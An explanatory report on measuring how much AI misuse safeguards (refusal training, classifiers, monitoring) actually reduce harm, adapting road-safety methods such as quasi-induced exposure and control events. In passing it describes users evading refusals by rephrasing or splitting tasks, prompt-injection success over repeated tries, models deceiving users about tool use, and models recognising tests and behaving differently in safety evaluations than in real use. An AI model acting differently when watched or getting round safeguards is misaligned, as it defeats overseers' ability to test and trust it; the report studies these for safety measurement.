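# Estimating the real-world effect of AI safety mitigations from observational deployment data

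## What the effect of a safeguard is, and why tests before release do not measure it

Companies that run general-purpose AI systems, such as chatbots and coding agents, try to keep people from using them to do harm, for example to write malware or plan an attack with a pathogen. A safeguard is any measure for reducing misuse of a system that people can already use. Its effect outside the laboratory is how much less misuse happens with it than would have happened without it.

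Road-safety researchers have worked for half a century on a similar problem, estimating how many deaths seat belts or air bags prevent. They rely mostly on observational data, meaning records of what happened on the road, where nobody assigned the features to cars at random. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began such evaluations in 1975. Kahane (2015), in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, combined them to estimate that these technologies saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. AI developers hold enormous amounts of deployment data, the records of how people use their systems, but it is much less clear whether the methods of crash research would work on those records.

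### Three safeguards and where they act

A misuse attempt is a request made in order to do harm, whether or not the system answers. If the system gives useful help, the attempt becomes completed misuse. Any harm comes later, when the person acts on the help.

Refusal training changes the model so that it declines harmful requests. Developers train the model on examples of proper refusals, then reward the responses preferred by human raters or by other AI systems applying written principles. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, acknowledges that such training alters surface behaviour and leaves the underlying capability in place. Users can still get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting a task into harmless-looking steps. A bigger problem for measurement is that everyone who uses the model gets the training in every conversation, so there is no comparison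 group among ordinary users. Developers sometimes give vetted researchers a version with weaker refusals, but these researchers are not the people whose misuse is the concern.

A classifier is a separate filter that reads requests before the model responds, or responses before the user sees them, and can block them. Some classifiers are ordinary language models instructed to judge whether a text is harmful. Others are models trained for the job, or probes, which are small statistical tests on the main model's internal activity that need little compute. Many classifiers produce a score, and the developer picks the threshold above which the system blocks the text. A stricter threshold blocks more misuse but also more legitimate requests, such as students' questions about toxicology, so a classifier's effect depends on its threshold.

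Monitoring reviews usage after the fact. Software flags conversations, people judge the unclear cases, and the developer may warn the user, close the account or go to the authorities. By then the model has usually answered, so monitoring does little about the attempt that triggers it. It can still prevent the same person's next attempt, stop them from using the help they received to do harm, and perhaps deter other people from trying. Any benefit therefore lies mostly in events that never reach the review queue.

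Developers stack these measures. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, a survey from August 2026, maps five practices, including filtering the training data and controlling who gets access. Stacking complicates measurement because the effect of one layer depends on what the others already stop.

### Effectiveness, counterfactuals and confounding

Crash researchers report a feature's effectiveness, the percentage by which it lowers the rate of the outcome:

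effectiveness = 1 − (rate with the feature ÷ rate without it)

If drivers die at a rate of 8 per billion miles with a safety feature and would have died at a rate of 10 without it, the feature's effectiveness is 20%. The second rate, called the counterfactual rate, is hard to estimate because it is for the same cars, drivers and roads without the feature, which nobody ever observes. Observational methods all use the rate of some real group in its place. NHTSA usually uses the same make and model from just before the feature was introduced.

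The number of lives a safeguard saves depends on how many deaths remain for it to prevent, as well as on the percentage it prevents. Kahane takes 1,000 unbelted drivers killed in frontal collisions between vehicles, in cars with 1960 technology. Steering columns that absorb energy cut these deaths by 12.1%, saving 121 people. Three-point belts cut the remaining 879 deaths by 42%, saving 369. Air bags, which cut deaths by 25.3% for belted drivers, then save 129 of the last 510. If air bags had come first, the same percentage would have saved 253 people. Kahane finds that effectiveness stays fairly stable over time for belts, frontal air bags and stability control, while the number of lives saved each year changes with how many cars have the feature and how far people drive them. Similarly, a classifier added to a model that already refuses most harmful requests will stop few extra ones, and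 its developer could wrongly conclude that the classifier is poor.

Confounding occurs when the compared groups differ in something besides the feature that also affects the outcome. It can make an effective safeguard appear to increase misuse. This could happen if a developer ran a classifier mostly on new, anonymous accounts, where misuse is common, and seldom on established ones, even if the classifier halved completed misuse in both groups.

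| | Classifier on | Classifier off |
|---|---|---|
| New accounts | 225 in 900,000 requests (25 per 100,000) | 50 in 100,000 requests (50 per 100,000) |
| Established accounts | 2 in 100,000 requests (2 per 100,000) | 36 in 900,000 requests (4 per 100,000) |
| All accounts | 227 in 1,000,000 requests (22.7 per 100,000) | 86 in 1,000,000 requests (8.6 per 100,000) |

The bottom row gives an effectiveness of 1 − 22.7/8.6, or about minus 164%, which would mean that the classifier more than doubles misuse. The correct comparison is with the same million requests with the classifier off. Those would have produced 450 + 4 = 454 completed misuses instead of 227, so the classifier halved misuse. Splitting the data by account type corrects the error here, but only because account type is recorded. If the groups differ in what people intend, the data may not include a variable that separates them.

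Real crash data contain a milder version, with the right sign and the wrong size. Deaths per mile among occupants of American cars and light trucks fell by 81% from 1960 to 2012, and it would be easy to credit the cars. Kahane attributes a 56% reduction in risk to vehicle technology and almost exactly as much, 57%, to everything else: motorways, measures against drunk driving, quicker ambulances, and the baby-boom generation growing out of its most dangerous driving years. (The two reductions multiply: 0.44 × 0.43 is about 0.19.)

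### Four different effects

Even if we knew exactly what would have happened without the classifier, "the effect of the classifier" could mean at least four things, and their values could differ widely. Suppose that each month 1,000 people try to get harmful help from one AI system. Each person stops after succeeding or after ten failed attempts. An attempt succeeds half the time without the classifier and one time in ten with it. After the classifier launches, 400 of the 1,000 immediately switch to another system, where 80% of them get the help they want. Of the people who get help from either system, 10% go on to cause harm, compared with 4% of those who don't and rely on search engines and books instead.

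| Effect | Without | With | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt: chance that one request gets help | 50% | 10% | 80% |
| Per user: chance that someone who stays gets help within ten tries | 99.9% | 65% | 35% |
| On the platform: people who get help there | 999 | 391 | 61% |
| In the world: people who cause harm | 100 | 83 | 17% |

The figure drops from 80% to 35% because people keep trying, and someone who fails nine times in ten will still probably get through in ten tries. The platform figure rises to 61% because 400 people have left, and it is the figure most likely to make the developer look better than it should. Of those 400, 320 get help elsewhere. This is displacement, misuse that moves to another system when one system blocks it, and one company's records show only that these people left. The bottom row is lower still because some people succeed without any AI.

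A count of blocked requests measures none of the four. In this example, the logs would contain about 2,000 misuse attempts a month without the classifier and 3,900 with it, because blocked people try again. The company could truthfully announce 3,500 failed attempts in a month when 17 fewer people caused harm than would have without the classifier. Cars are simpler in this respect because drivers don't retry a crash, though some may drive more aggressively once they trust their antilock brakes.

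The example treats attempts as independent, which favours the safeguard because real attackers learn from failure. The gap between the share of attempts stopped and the share of attackers stopped also appears in reported results for prompt injection, in which crafted input gets round a model's safeguards. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers with ten tries succeed about half the time. If their tries were independent, each would succeed just under 7% of the time, so the defence would stop about 93% of attempts but only about half of the attackers.

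### What tests before release measure

Before release, developers learn about safeguards largely through red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and through benchmarks, fixed lists of harmful requests on which they compute a refusal rate. In *The PPOu Framework*, Goldstein and Sastry (2024) distinguish whether a system can serve a malicious purpose at all (possibility), how well it serves that purpose (performance), and whether people actually use it that way (use). They class red-teaming as a test of possibility, where a single success is enough, and static benchmarks as a test of performance. Evidence of actual use has to come from other sources, such as a company's monitoring or journalists' investigations, and they warn that it is a skewed sample because people who misuse a system try to hide it.

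A red team's success rate does not estimate how often other people would succeed, and is not meant to. According to the Frontier Model Forum, many developers give testers at least the access they expect real adversaries to have, and sometimes more, such as raised usage limits or the model's weights (its internal parameters), so that estimates of risk err on the high side. This is sensible for finding weaknesses, but a tester's success after thirty hours cannot be converted into a rate of completed misuse without knowing how many people try, for how long and with what skill. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises also end as soon as harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with ordinary tools such as web search. The world effect cannot be worked out without that baseline, which is 4% in the invented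 case above.

Refusal rates have a different weakness. They depend on the mix of requests in the benchmark, which may not match the mix that real misusers send. If a model refuses 99% of crude requests and 50% of disguised ones, it scores 74.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. But if real misusers disguise nine requests in ten, a share the benchmark does not measure, the model refuses only about 55% of their requests.

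*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines how well tests at OpenAI predict behaviour after release. It tracked how often models of the GPT-5 series produced disallowed content or misbehaved in other ways, such as deceiving users about their use of tools. OpenAI's standard test uses real prompts that earlier models had handled badly. Among kinds of disallowed content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, this test predicted the direction of change correctly in 7 of 13 cases, about as well as chance. The paper also tested deployment simulation, which takes real conversations with the old model, removes its last response, has the new model write that response instead, and counts the failures. This method got 12 of the 13 right.

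Thirteen cases is not many, and the outcome was bad behaviour by the model, which is not the same as misuse by a person. The method was less good at forecasting exact rates. On the scoring rule that the researchers fixed in advance, it did not beat the assumption that the old model's rates would continue, and its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. Still, of the pre-release methods here it comes closest to a counterfactual, because it runs the same conversations through two different models. It can estimate only the effect per attempt, because users in a replayed conversation cannot rephrase, give up or switch to another service. It also cannot measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), and serious misuse may well be rarer than that.

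Models can also often tell tests from real use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It labelled at least 98.9% of the transcripts from every traditional test as tests, and about 5% of the real conversations. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models in their study did worse in safety tests of AI agents than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was under evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for, rightly or wrongly, changed the results considerably. These tests concerned agents that run into warnings and restrictions, not people seeking harmful help, so the gap may not run in the same direction for misuse. Even so, it is risky to treat any test score as an upper or lower bound on what happens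 in use.

This fits Bengio and colleagues' assessment of the whole field. They find "important evidence gaps" about the real-world effectiveness of safeguards, partly because developers build and release models so fast that evaluators struggle to test safeguards under realistic conditions or collect data systematically. Attackers' methods also change in the meantime. Bengio and colleagues cite an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. Some developers now set out their evidence in structured arguments called safety cases, but these also need the missing data on real-world effectiveness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published three months after the update, still lists limited evidence on effectiveness across real-world uses as a key challenge for policymakers, and adds that developers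 vary widely in how much information they share.

### Why trials are rare, and what the records hold

A randomised trial would solve the counterfactual problem by assigning the safeguard at random, but such trials are rare in both fields. For cars, this is partly because of scale. In 2012, 21,696 occupants of cars and light trucks died in the United States over 2,653 billion miles. At 12,000 miles per vehicle a year, that is about one death a year per 10,000 vehicles. A trial would need millions of vehicles and a manufacturer willing to leave a promising feature out of half of them.

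An AI developer could randomise a classifier fairly easily, since software already decides which requests pass through it. But a control group means knowingly answering dangerous requests that the system could have blocked. To test refusal training, the developer would also have to run a second model without that training. One person with several accounts may land in both groups, and the developer cannot see whatever harm follows.

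Both fields therefore rely on records. The main American crash file, the Fatality Analysis Reporting System, is a census of fatal crashes since 1975. The National Automotive Sampling System covers less severe crashes through a probability sample of those that police report, with a detailed investigation of each. From the record of a fatal case, Kahane could work out which safety features the vehicle had, then apply the effectiveness figure for the type of crash, the seat, the person's age and whether they wore a belt. These files omit people who did not crash. Estimates of miles driven come from separate sources, and a researcher rarely knows how far the cars with a particular feature were driven, or by whom.

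Deployment logs can hold each request and answer, the earlier conversation, the account's history and any classifier scores, but privacy limits what researchers can use. The 1.3 million conversations that Williams and colleagues analysed came only from ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that connects directly to the models. Independent researchers see even less because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with them.

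The developer knows its total traffic exactly, which no road-safety agency does, but it does not know what its users intend. The same question about how a pathogen spreads can come from a vaccine researcher or from someone who hopes to spread it, so the developer cannot simply count misuse attempts. It cannot count harms either, because its log ends at the model's answer. Crash researchers know the number of deaths but have to estimate the miles driven, and they have found methods that do not require the mileage.

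## Exposure: how crash records supply their own comparison

To turn a count of crashes into a rate, researchers need to know the exposure, which is how much opportunity the cars had to crash. Exposure is usually measured in miles driven, but researchers rarely know the mileage separately for cars with and without a feature such as automatic brakes, because traffic counters don't detect which cars have it.

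*An Empirical Validation of Quasi-induced Exposure* (Lighthizer, 1989), a doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, describes the difficulties of measuring exposure. Mileage totals rest on a series of assumptions and are extremely hard to split by the driver's age or sex, and surveys that could supply this detail take a lot of time and money. Even accurate mileage would be an imperfect measure, because a mile in dense traffic and a fast mile on an empty road offer different opportunities to crash. Some evaluators use years of insurance cover instead, which treats a car driven 5,000 miles a year the same as one driven 25,000.

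The alternative is to estimate exposure from the crash records themselves. Davis, Stern and colleagues, in *Estimating the Safety Effects of Automated Vehicle Technologies*, trace the idea to papers by Thorpe in 1967 and Carr in 1970. If some kind of crash happens to cars simply because they are on the road, and the feature has no influence on it, the number of such crashes rises and falls with exposure and can stand in for it. These crashes are the control events, and the crashes that the feature should prevent are the relevant events. For automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when the car is about to hit something ahead, the relevant event is running into the back of another car, and the usual control event is getting hit from behind. Estimating effectiveness from the ratio of relevant to control events is called quasi-induced exposure.

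### Why exposure cancels

Let E₀ be the exposure of the cars without the feature and E₁ the exposure of the cars with it. Nobody knows either number. Let r be the risk of a relevant crash per unit of exposure without the feature, c the risk of a control crash, and e the effectiveness. The four counts in the records should then be, apart from chance:

| | Without the feature | With the feature |
|---|---|---|
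| Relevant crashes | E₀ × r | E₁ × r × (1 − e) |
| Control crashes | E₀ × c | E₁ × c |

Dividing relevant by control crashes gives r/c in the first column and (r/c) × (1 − e) in the second. Exposure has dropped out of both. Dividing the second result by the first removes the two risks as well and leaves 1 − e, so:

effectiveness = 1 − (relevant ÷ control, with the feature) ÷ (relevant ÷ control, without it)

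The quantity after the minus sign is called the odds ratio. Suppose that cars without the feature had 1,000 relevant and 2,000 control crashes, and cars with it had 300 relevant and 1,200 control crashes. The ratios of relevant to control crashes are 0.5 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 0.5 and the feature prevents an estimated 50% of relevant crashes. The equipped cars had 60% as many control crashes as the others, which implies 60% as much exposure. Without the feature they should therefore have had 600 relevant crashes, but they had 300. Comparing 300 directly with 1,000 would have given an estimate of 70%.

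The estimate is subject to chance. The standard error of the logarithm of the odds ratio is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts. Here it is √(1/300 + 1/1,200 + 1/1,000 + 1/2,000), or about 0.075, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 57%. The count of 300 contributes more than half of the sum, and in general the smallest of the four counts limits the precision.

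The cancelling depends on the feature leaving control crashes alone. It might not. A car that brakes abruptly by itself could surprise the driver behind and get hit more often. If that raised control crashes by 10%, only 1,200 ÷ 1.1 = 1,091 of the equipped cars' control crashes would reflect exposure. The expected number of relevant crashes would be 545 instead of 600, and the 300 that happened would mean an effectiveness of 45%. The general correction is:

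true effectiveness = 1 − odds ratio × (1 + proportional change in control crashes)

If a feature that appeared to prevent 50% of relevant crashes also lowered control crashes by 10%, it would actually be preventing 55%. More data would not reveal an error in either direction, since all four counts would grow together. The error is proportional to the odds ratio, so it is largest for weak features. If a feature raised control crashes by 10% and appeared to prevent 5% of relevant crashes, it would actually be increasing relevant crashes by about 4.5%.

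The derivation also requires r/c to be the same for both groups of cars. If buyers of the feature are half as likely as other people to have either kind of crash, r and c both halve and the estimate does not change. Differences that affect one kind of crash more than the other do bias it. For example, drivers who follow too closely hit other cars more often but are not hit much more often. If they tend not to buy automatic braking, the estimate attributes to the brakes a difference that is due to the buyers.

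### The General Motors studies

Researchers at the University of Michigan have applied the method to General Motors cars in a series of studies. An early one, *Analysis of the Field Effectiveness of General Motors Production Active Safety* (Leslie, Kiefer and colleagues, 2019), used the company's list of which features each of 3.8 million cars had. General Motors paid for the study and employed two of its four researchers. They matched the cars' identification numbers to police reports from ten states and found 123,377 cars that had crashed.

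Cars with neither automatic braking nor a collision alert had hit another car 8,645 times and been hit from behind 14,695 times. For cars with automatic braking, the counts were 1,178 and 3,808. These raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.526 and an effectiveness of 47%, compared with the published estimate of 46%. Cars with a camera-based alert, which warns the driver but does not brake, had 21% fewer relevant crashes.

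The small difference between 47% and 46% comes from logistic regression, the standard way of adjusting for differences between groups. The regression predicts whether a crash in the data is of the relevant or the control type:

log(odds that the crash is relevant) = β₀ + β₁ × (1 if the car has the feature, otherwise 0) + terms for covariates

Effectiveness is 1 − exp(β₁). Without covariates, exp(β₁) is the odds ratio from the four counts. The covariates are other recorded facts that might affect the mix of crashes. In this study they are the driver's age and sex, the speed limit, alcohol or drugs, distraction, fatigue, weather, the road surface, and the type and model of car. They correct r/c only for recorded differences.

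The adjustment matters much more when there are few crashes. The regression estimated that automatic reverse braking and the parking aids that came with it prevented 81% of backing crashes. The raw counts, which include only 40 such crashes among equipped cars, give 66%. Cars with automatic pedestrian braking had only six pedestrian crashes, and the estimated reduction of 13% was not statistically significant. Leslie and colleagues calculated that they would need over 450,000 matched cars to reliably detect a 25% reduction.

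Each feature needs its own argument for the control event. Getting hit from behind would be a poor control for headlights, because it happens by day as well as by night and has little to do with how far the driver can see. The study compared crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and animals on unlit roads at night with the same kinds of crashes in daylight, when headlights should make no difference. Automatic high beams reduced the night-time crashes by 35%. About 97% of these crashes involved animals, so the result provides little direct evidence about crashes with people. Getting hit from behind, the standard control, also caused a difficulty for lane-change warnings, because a driver who cuts in front of another car may get hit from behind as a result. The researchers counted these crashes as relevant events when the police report recorded a lane change.

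### The PARTS study of 2025

The largest application so far comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (November 2025) covers 98 million vehicles of 168 models from nine manufacturers, for model years 2015 to 2023. The analysts linked these vehicles by identification number to police reports of 21.2 million crashes in 16 states between 2016 and 2023. They found 7.7 million crash-involved vehicles, of which 2.1 million were in crashes of the types they needed.

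The control event was the same for every feature. The car had to take a hit from behind in a crash between exactly two vehicles, and it could not be parked or reversing. There were separate relevant events for the different kinds of feature:

- For automatic emergency braking, the car hit the vehicle in front, again in a two-vehicle crash.
- For pedestrian braking, the front of the car hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other person outside a vehicle.
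- For the lane features, a single car left the road. These were lane departure warning, which alerts the driver, lane keeping assistance, which nudges the steering, and lane centring assistance, which steers continuously.

PARTS ran a logistic regression for each set of features, with covariates for the driver, the road, the weather, the state, the speed limit and the car. It ran separate regressions for all crashes, for those with at least a moderate injury and for those with a serious or fatal injury. All of them used the same control crashes, which included every level of injury because they were meant to represent driving in general. The estimates below are percentage reductions, with 95% intervals in brackets.

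| Feature | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or fatal injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 49.1 (48.5 to 49.7) | 55.3 (53.8 to 56.8) | 41.8 (36.2 to 46.9) |
| Pedestrian braking | 8.5 (3.6 to 13.2) | 7.9 (2.1 to 13.3) | 10.0 (1.5 to 17.8) |
| Lane departure warning alone | 2 (−0.5 to 4.7) | 5 (−0.7 to 9.4) | not significant |
| Warning and lane keeping | 5.3 (3.1 to 7.4) | 9.2 (5.1 to 13.2) | not significant |
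| Warning, keeping and centring | 4.4 (1.3 to 7.4) | 10.6 (4.9 to 15.9) | 12 (0.9 to 21.2) |

For pedestrian braking, "all crashes" means all crashes with a reported injury, since police reports miss many of the others.

The estimated effectiveness of automatic braking does not rise steadily with crash severity. PARTS points out that serious and fatal crashes more often involve very high speeds or impaired drivers, which the systems were not built to handle. The 55.3% estimate for injury crashes includes both crashes that were prevented and crashes that still happened but were too mild to injure anyone, and the method cannot separate the two.

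The estimated effect of pedestrian braking is much smaller than the 49.1%, but with 17,220 relevant crashes it is distinguishable from zero, unlike the estimate from the General Motors data. Lane departure warning alone had no significant effect at any level of injury, even with more than 146,000 relevant crashes in the analysis. A warning that partly works in principle may do almost nothing on the road if drivers ignore it or switch it off.

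PARTS also looked for conditions in which automatic braking works less well, and found lower effectiveness for older drivers, male drivers, bad weather, poor road surfaces and fleet vehicles such as rental cars. A later PARTS analysis, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), found that among cars that hit another from behind, equipped cars were overrepresented when the driver was older, on curves and on wintry roads. This fits the earlier result, but equipped cars may also be overrepresented because they are driven more in those conditions, and PARTS describes the findings as associations, not measurements of effectiveness.

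### Weaknesses of the PARTS estimates

PARTS records what the factory fitted to each car, but not whether the system was on when the car crashed. The 2026 analysis has the same gap. The method therefore measures the effect of owning the equipment, however drivers use it. If a lane system does nothing when off and half of drivers turn it off, a measured effect of 5% corresponds to 10% among those who leave it on, assuming the two groups are otherwise alike. Leslie and colleagues report that General Motors shipped lane keeping assistance switched off, and that drivers often disabled lane departure warnings while leaving automatic braking and collision alerts on. Part of the gap between braking and lane features in the table may therefore come from differences in use rather than in the technology.

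**Few new cars lack automatic braking.** Newer cars have fewer relevant crashes relative to control crashes even without the feature, so the regression should compare cars of the same age. It can do that as long as each model year contains cars with and without it. By model year 2019, only about half of the crashed cars lacked automatic braking, and PARTS judged that too few did in later years. It therefore estimated how the odds of a relevant crash changed from one model year to the next among unequipped cars of 2015 to 2019, assumed the trend continued, and subtracted it from the results for later years.

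Suppose the trend was −0.03 a year on the logarithmic scale, and the coefficient for equipped 2023 cars, compared with unequipped 2019 cars, was −0.80. Without correction, this gives an effectiveness of 1 − exp(−0.80), or 55%. Four years of trend account for −0.12 of the coefficient, which leaves −0.68 and an effectiveness of 49%. The real correction works the same way, and nobody can check its assumption that the trend continued after 2019, because almost no 2023 cars are unequipped. This affects one of the study's more encouraging findings, that the effectiveness of automatic braking rose from 45.5% in 2015 to 2017 cars to 51.6% in 2021 to 2023 cars. The later figure depends entirely on the projected trend. If ordinary improvements in new cars sped up after 2019, they account for some of the apparent progress in braking.

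Davis and colleagues studied rear-end crashes on the motorways of Minneapolis and St Paul in 2020 and estimated that automatic braking prevented about 80% of them, compared with 34% to 49% in the studies they cite for comparison. Their model did not adjust for vehicle age or anything else, so it compared equipped cars, most of them recent, with cars of every age. That probably explains much of the difference, although they also had to infer from incomplete records which cars had automatic braking.

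**Getting hit from behind is a poor control for leaving the road.** It suits automatic braking because every rear-end crash involves a striking car and a struck car on the same road in the same traffic. Road departures happen disproportionately in rural areas with high speed limits, where fewer vehicles are around to hit a car from behind. PARTS acknowledges this mismatch, and an invented example shows how it could mislead. Suppose that a lane feature has no effect, and that per million miles, cars have 2 road departures and 1 hit from behind on rural roads, and 0.5 road departures and 4 hits from behind in towns.

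| | Cars without the feature | Cars with the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Rural miles (millions) | 500 | 300 |
| Town miles (millions) | 500 | 700 |
| Road departures | 1,250 | 950 |
| Hits from behind | 2,500 | 3,100 |
| Ratio | 0.50 | 0.31 |

The odds ratio is 0.61, and the useless feature appears to prevent 39% of road departures because its buyers live in towns. A comparison per mile would be less wrong, giving an apparent reduction of 24%. Adjusting for the speed limit, which is among the covariates, would remove some of this error in practice, but it is hard to say whether it would remove enough when the effects being estimated are only 4% or 5%.

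**PARTS had too few fatal crashes to analyze them separately from serious injuries.** When it tried, the regression produced unstable results. It also cites earlier work suggesting that the method's assumptions may fail for fatal crashes, and plans to use the national census of fatal crashes with another measure of exposure.

Scharber (2024), an analyst at NHTSA, had already applied the usual method to that census in *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, and found that models with lane keeping assistance were 24% less likely to be in a fatal road departure, with an interval from 2% to 42%. Every crash in the census involves a death, including the control crashes, so whether a control crash gets into the data depends partly on how well the cars protect their occupants, which is unrelated to exposure. Scharber warns that the result may include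 the benefit of other features sold with lane keeping, such as automatic braking. The figure is well above earlier estimates for road departures of all severities. Scharber gives these as 8% for an earlier PARTS study, 9% for Toyota cars and 15% for a later Michigan study of General Motors cars. The studies cover different carmakers and differ in what they count as leaving the road, so the spread is not a simple measure of error.

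### Testing the control event

Researchers were using the method long before anyone tested its main assumption thoroughly. In the version Lighthizer examined, they sort the drivers in each two-car crash into at fault and not at fault, and treat those not at fault as a random sample of everybody on the road. If men are 70% of the drivers at fault and 60% of the others, men cause more than their share of crashes.

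Lighthizer tested this in two ways, one of which was to count traffic on Interstate 94 in south-west Michigan. The share of men among car drivers agreed reasonably well with the share among not-at-fault drivers in the crash files, but results for other variables, such as vehicle type, were mixed. That stretch of road had too few crashes for firm conclusions.

The other test checked for consistency within the crash files. If drivers not at fault are a random sample of traffic, men and women who cause crashes should run into the same mix of people. On Michigan's state-numbered routes, the driver not at fault was male in 61.7% of the crashes that men caused and 59.7% of those that women caused. Lighthizer took the closeness of these figures as support, but it is weaker evidence than the field count. If some drivers were hit more than their share by men and women alike, perhaps because they braked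 erratically, both percentages would shift together and still match. Lighthizer also mentions a continuing debate over whether the "innocent" drivers are completely innocent.

A direct test needs the mileage of individual cars, which carmakers now have for many vehicles. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used odometer readings from 8.6 million vehicles, supplied by nine manufacturers. The readings were taken at dealer visits or sent by the cars. Each manufacturer contributed data on one small sport utility model and one pickup model from model years 2018 to 2023. The analysts estimated each car's mileage at the end of every calendar year, mostly by interpolating between readings, and linked these estimates to the crash records. They could then calculate effectiveness from crash rates per mile and also check the control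 event.

| | With automatic braking | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles driven (millions) | 66,761 | 23,680 | |
| Hit the car in front | 6,104 | 5,213 | |
| Got hit from behind | 25,925 | 10,502 | |
| Hit the car in front, per million miles | 0.091 | 0.220 | 0.42 |
| Got hit from behind, per million miles | 0.388 | 0.443 | 0.88 |
| Hit the car in front, per hit from behind | 0.235 | 0.496 | 0.47 |

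The raw counts put effectiveness at 58% by mileage and 53% by control crashes. The two estimates differ because equipped cars were hit from behind 12% less often per mile, as the fifth row shows (0.47 × 0.88 is about 0.42). Adjusting for model year, state, calendar year and whether the car belonged to a fleet brought the estimates closer together, to 50% by mileage (47% to 53%) and 48% by control crashes (44% to 51%). After the same adjustment, equipped cars were hit from behind 6% less often (1% to 10%). When PARTS ran the regression on individual cars instead of grouped totals, the interval for that 6% widened to between −3% and 14%, so the difference may be partly or wholly due to chance.

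This is good evidence that control crashes can replace mileage for automatic braking. But both estimates have the same relevant crashes in the numerator, so if buyers of automatic braking follow other cars less closely than other drivers do, both are too high. Also, only 44% of the crashed cars of these models had usable mileage.

PARTS interprets the 6% as a sign that its usual method slightly underestimates effectiveness. If automatic braking prevents some hits from behind, the correction derived above turns 48% into 51%. But the 6% could equally mean that equipped cars were driven in lighter traffic, or by people whom other drivers hit less often. In that case, the control crashes would be accounting for a difference in exposure that mileage misses, as intended, and the 48% would need no correction. The mileage data cannot distinguish between these explanations because they contain no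 information about the driver, the road or the time of day.

A difference of three percentage points matters little for automatic braking, although it is about five times the margin of error PARTS gives for its 49.1% estimate. It matters a great deal for lane keeping assistance, which has an estimated effect of only 5.3%. Correcting for a 6% fall in control crashes would raise that estimate to 11%, and correcting for an equal rise would lower it to about zero. PARTS also ran the mileage check on active lane systems and got 13% by mileage and 15% by control crashes. These estimates are close, but the interval around the mileage estimate runs from −25% to 40%, so the check is too imprecise to show whether the control crashes are reliable for the feature where they are most in doubt.

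## Control events for AI misuse: is there a request the safeguard cannot affect?

An AI developer can count each user's requests, but this count is the wrong measure of exposure to misuse, because a million extra requests from people planning holidays add nothing to the risk of a biological attack. The right measure is the number of misuse attempts. The developer cannot see that number, so it would have to use a control event as a proxy.

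Researchers already apply the crash version of the method to driverless cars, which are one kind of AI system. In the rear-end crashes analysed in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), driverless cars hit another vehicle 0.12 times for every time another vehicle hit them (95% interval 0.05 to 0.23). The ratio for human drivers is 1, since every such crash has one striking and one struck car. Abrupt braking could spoil the control event here too and overstate the driverless cars' advantage, so the study compared how often the cars were standing still at impact. Where two cars' paths crossed, 20% of driverless cars and 0.4% of human-driven ones were standing still. In rear-end crashes the figures were 52% and 65%, which showed no sign of the problem. This is only weak reassurance, because a car that brakes abruptly is often still moving when the car behind hits it.

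Getting hit from behind works as a control event largely because another driver causes it, and that driver usually doesn't know whether the car ahead has automatic brakes. With a chatbot, the same person sends both the harmful requests and the control requests, and seeing a refusal may change how many of either they send.

### The parts of the comparison

For a classifier that blocks requests for help with biological weapons, the relevant event is a harmful biology request that the system answers. The classifier cannot count these events because it failed to recognise them, so people or another model must label a sample of transcripts. The equipped group is the accounts whose traffic passes through the classifier, and the unequipped group is the accounts that use the same model without it. A developer might create an unequipped group on purpose, by launching the classifier in stages. It might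 also create one by accident, as when contractors for Anthropic ran about 133 million exchanges with its bioweapon classifiers off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

Refusal training and monitoring fit this scheme less well. Refusal training applies to all of a model's users, so there is no group without it to compare against. Monitoring can lead to a ban, which stops all of an account's requests, so none of them can serve as control events.

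As with crashes, the control event must meet two requirements. The classifier must not affect it, and its frequency must rise in proportion to misuse attempts.

### Three candidates

Harmless requests in the same subject, such as a student's question about how viruses replicate, are imperfect control events because classifiers block some of them. The classifiers tested in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder set. If a developer counted only answered questions, and its users asked questions like those in GPQA, the classifier would remove about 26% of the control events. By the correction formula for crashes, an apparent effectiveness of 50% would then mean a true effectiveness of 63%. The error would also change with each new version, since larger classifiers in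 the same tests generally made fewer of these mistakes. Counting all requests, including blocked ones, avoids the direct loss, but whatever blocked students do afterwards could still affect the count.

Harmless questions are even further from meeting the second requirement. Their number depends on students and researchers, and probably rises before exams. If the group without the classifier included many biology students, it would have many harmless questions for each misuse attempt, which would make the classifier look less effective than it is.

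Another option is to count policy violations in a domain that the classifier does not cover, such as requests for help with fraud. These at least come from people willing to break the rules, and a biology classifier has no direct effect on them. But fraud probably does not rise and fall with biological misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026 by people who, according to WDBO (2026), ranged from spyware vendors to state-sponsored propaganda groups. A company chooses which cases to publish, so these cases cannot establish how far the groups overlap. Still, there is little reason to expect the number of spyware vendors to track the number of people seeking a pathogen.

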